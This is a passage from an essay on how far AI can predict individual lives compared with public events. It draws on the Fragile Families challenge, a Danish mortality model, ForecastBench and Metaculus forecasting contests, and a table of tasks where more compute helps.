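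The organisers compared these entries with a simple regression that used four facts: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better than this regression. The accuracy of a prediction depended much more on the family than on the method. If one team was badly wrong about a child, the others usually were too.

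The teams used the methods of 2017, but newer ones haven't done much better, as the study by Cantrell and colleagues and the Dutch contest to predict births both showed. Some of the challenge's organisers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their lives had been so hard to predict. They concluded in 2024 that people should expect such unpredictability even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Some of what shapes a child's life happens after the survey or isn't recorded in it.

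A 2023 study by Savcisens, Lehmann and colleagues is the usual counterexample. They trained a transformer on records of about six million Danes and tested whether it could predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. In a test group where half had died, it was right about 78% of the time, which was better than older methods.

This would be less impressive in practice than it sounds. If 2% of people that age die within four years, and the model is equally accurate for those who die and those who survive, only about one in 15 of the people it predicted would die would do so in that time. Death is also one of the easier outcomes to predict, since illness and age are often warning signs.

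### Forecasting public events

AI has recently become much better at forecasting public events, which seems to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, since elections and wars are social too. In ForecastBench, a test that Epoch AI describes, models give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from databases of prices, conflicts and economic statistics.

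In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. A forecaster who gave a 68% chance to everything that happened would score about the same as the model, and one who gave 72% would score about the same as the superforecasters. The median member of the public had ranked second a year earlier, behind only the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025.

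In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' baseline in 2028, the median expert in 2030, and the median member of the public in 2033. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play down a win for AI, but the superforecasters it quotes raise fair objections. Their baseline dates from 2024, and the models answer different questions from the ones they answered. Many of the models' questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. The organisers also test several systems every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the baseline by luck.

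Metaculus has made a more direct comparison by giving the same questions to a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best bots. The humans won in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and their lead was larger at the end than at the start. In May 2026 they were still ahead of every individual bot. If the bots kept improving at the same rate, they would catch up around June 2027.

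Even if they do, that won't show that AI can predict a person's life. Someone predicting whether a government will fall next month can read yesterday's polls, its members' statements and a market price that combines thousands of guesses. Someone predicting a nine-year-old's school grades six years from now has no such published information about her. Public events also often result from the actions of many people, whose individual differences partly cancel out. For example, it is much easier to predict how many families in a city will face eviction than which ones.

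The two kinds of test also measure different things. A bot that beats the superforecasters makes better use of the available information than they do, but that information may still be poor. On a question as random as a coin toss, the best possible forecaster does no better than a beginner who says 50%.

Narayanan and Kapoor went too far when they wrote that prediction was the one thing deep learning was really bad at, and they later called that paragraph oversimplified. Their narrower point, that more training examples can't make up for missing information, still holds.

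### Where more compute helps

The causes of past success work better for some tasks than for others. The entries in this table are rough judgments.

| Task | Can a program check the answer? | How much data is there? | Does the available information settle the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs and tested code | Yes | Plenty, and models can make more | Yes |
| Essays and fiction | No, and people disagree | Plenty | There is no single answer |
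| Driving | Partly, since crashes are clear but rare | Plenty for ordinary traffic, little for strange situations | Mostly |
| Housework by robots | Partly | Little outside simulations | Mostly |
| Public events | Yes, after a wait | Plenty for prices and weather, less for politics | Partly |
| One person's life | Yes, after years | Large registers that leave out a lot | Mostly not |

Compute helps most with proofs and code. A model can attempt a proof a million times while a program rejects the wrong attempts, and the successful ones become new training data, so the shortage of human text hardly matters here. The reasons to expect further gains in mathematics clearly still hold, even if compute grows more slowly after 2030.

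Housework is harder because robots have little data to learn from. In the 2025 interview, Sutskever said that robots can become dexterous with a huge amount of training in simulation, but that a robot learning a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person "seems very out of reach". A company could collect the missing data by putting enough robots into homes, so progress depends partly on whether anyone will pay for that. By contrast, nobody can collect all the data needed to predict a nine-year-old's grades at 15, because many of the events that will determine them haven't happened yet.

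The problem for fiction is instead that quality is hard to judge. Language models have trained on far more good prose than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet Zvi still considers them remarkably bad at writing. A company can have its model write a million stories overnight, but no program can reliably pick the best one, and readers will disagree. Trial and error therefore gives much weaker guidance for stories than for proofs, and extra compute can't fix that until somebody finds a better way to judge stories.
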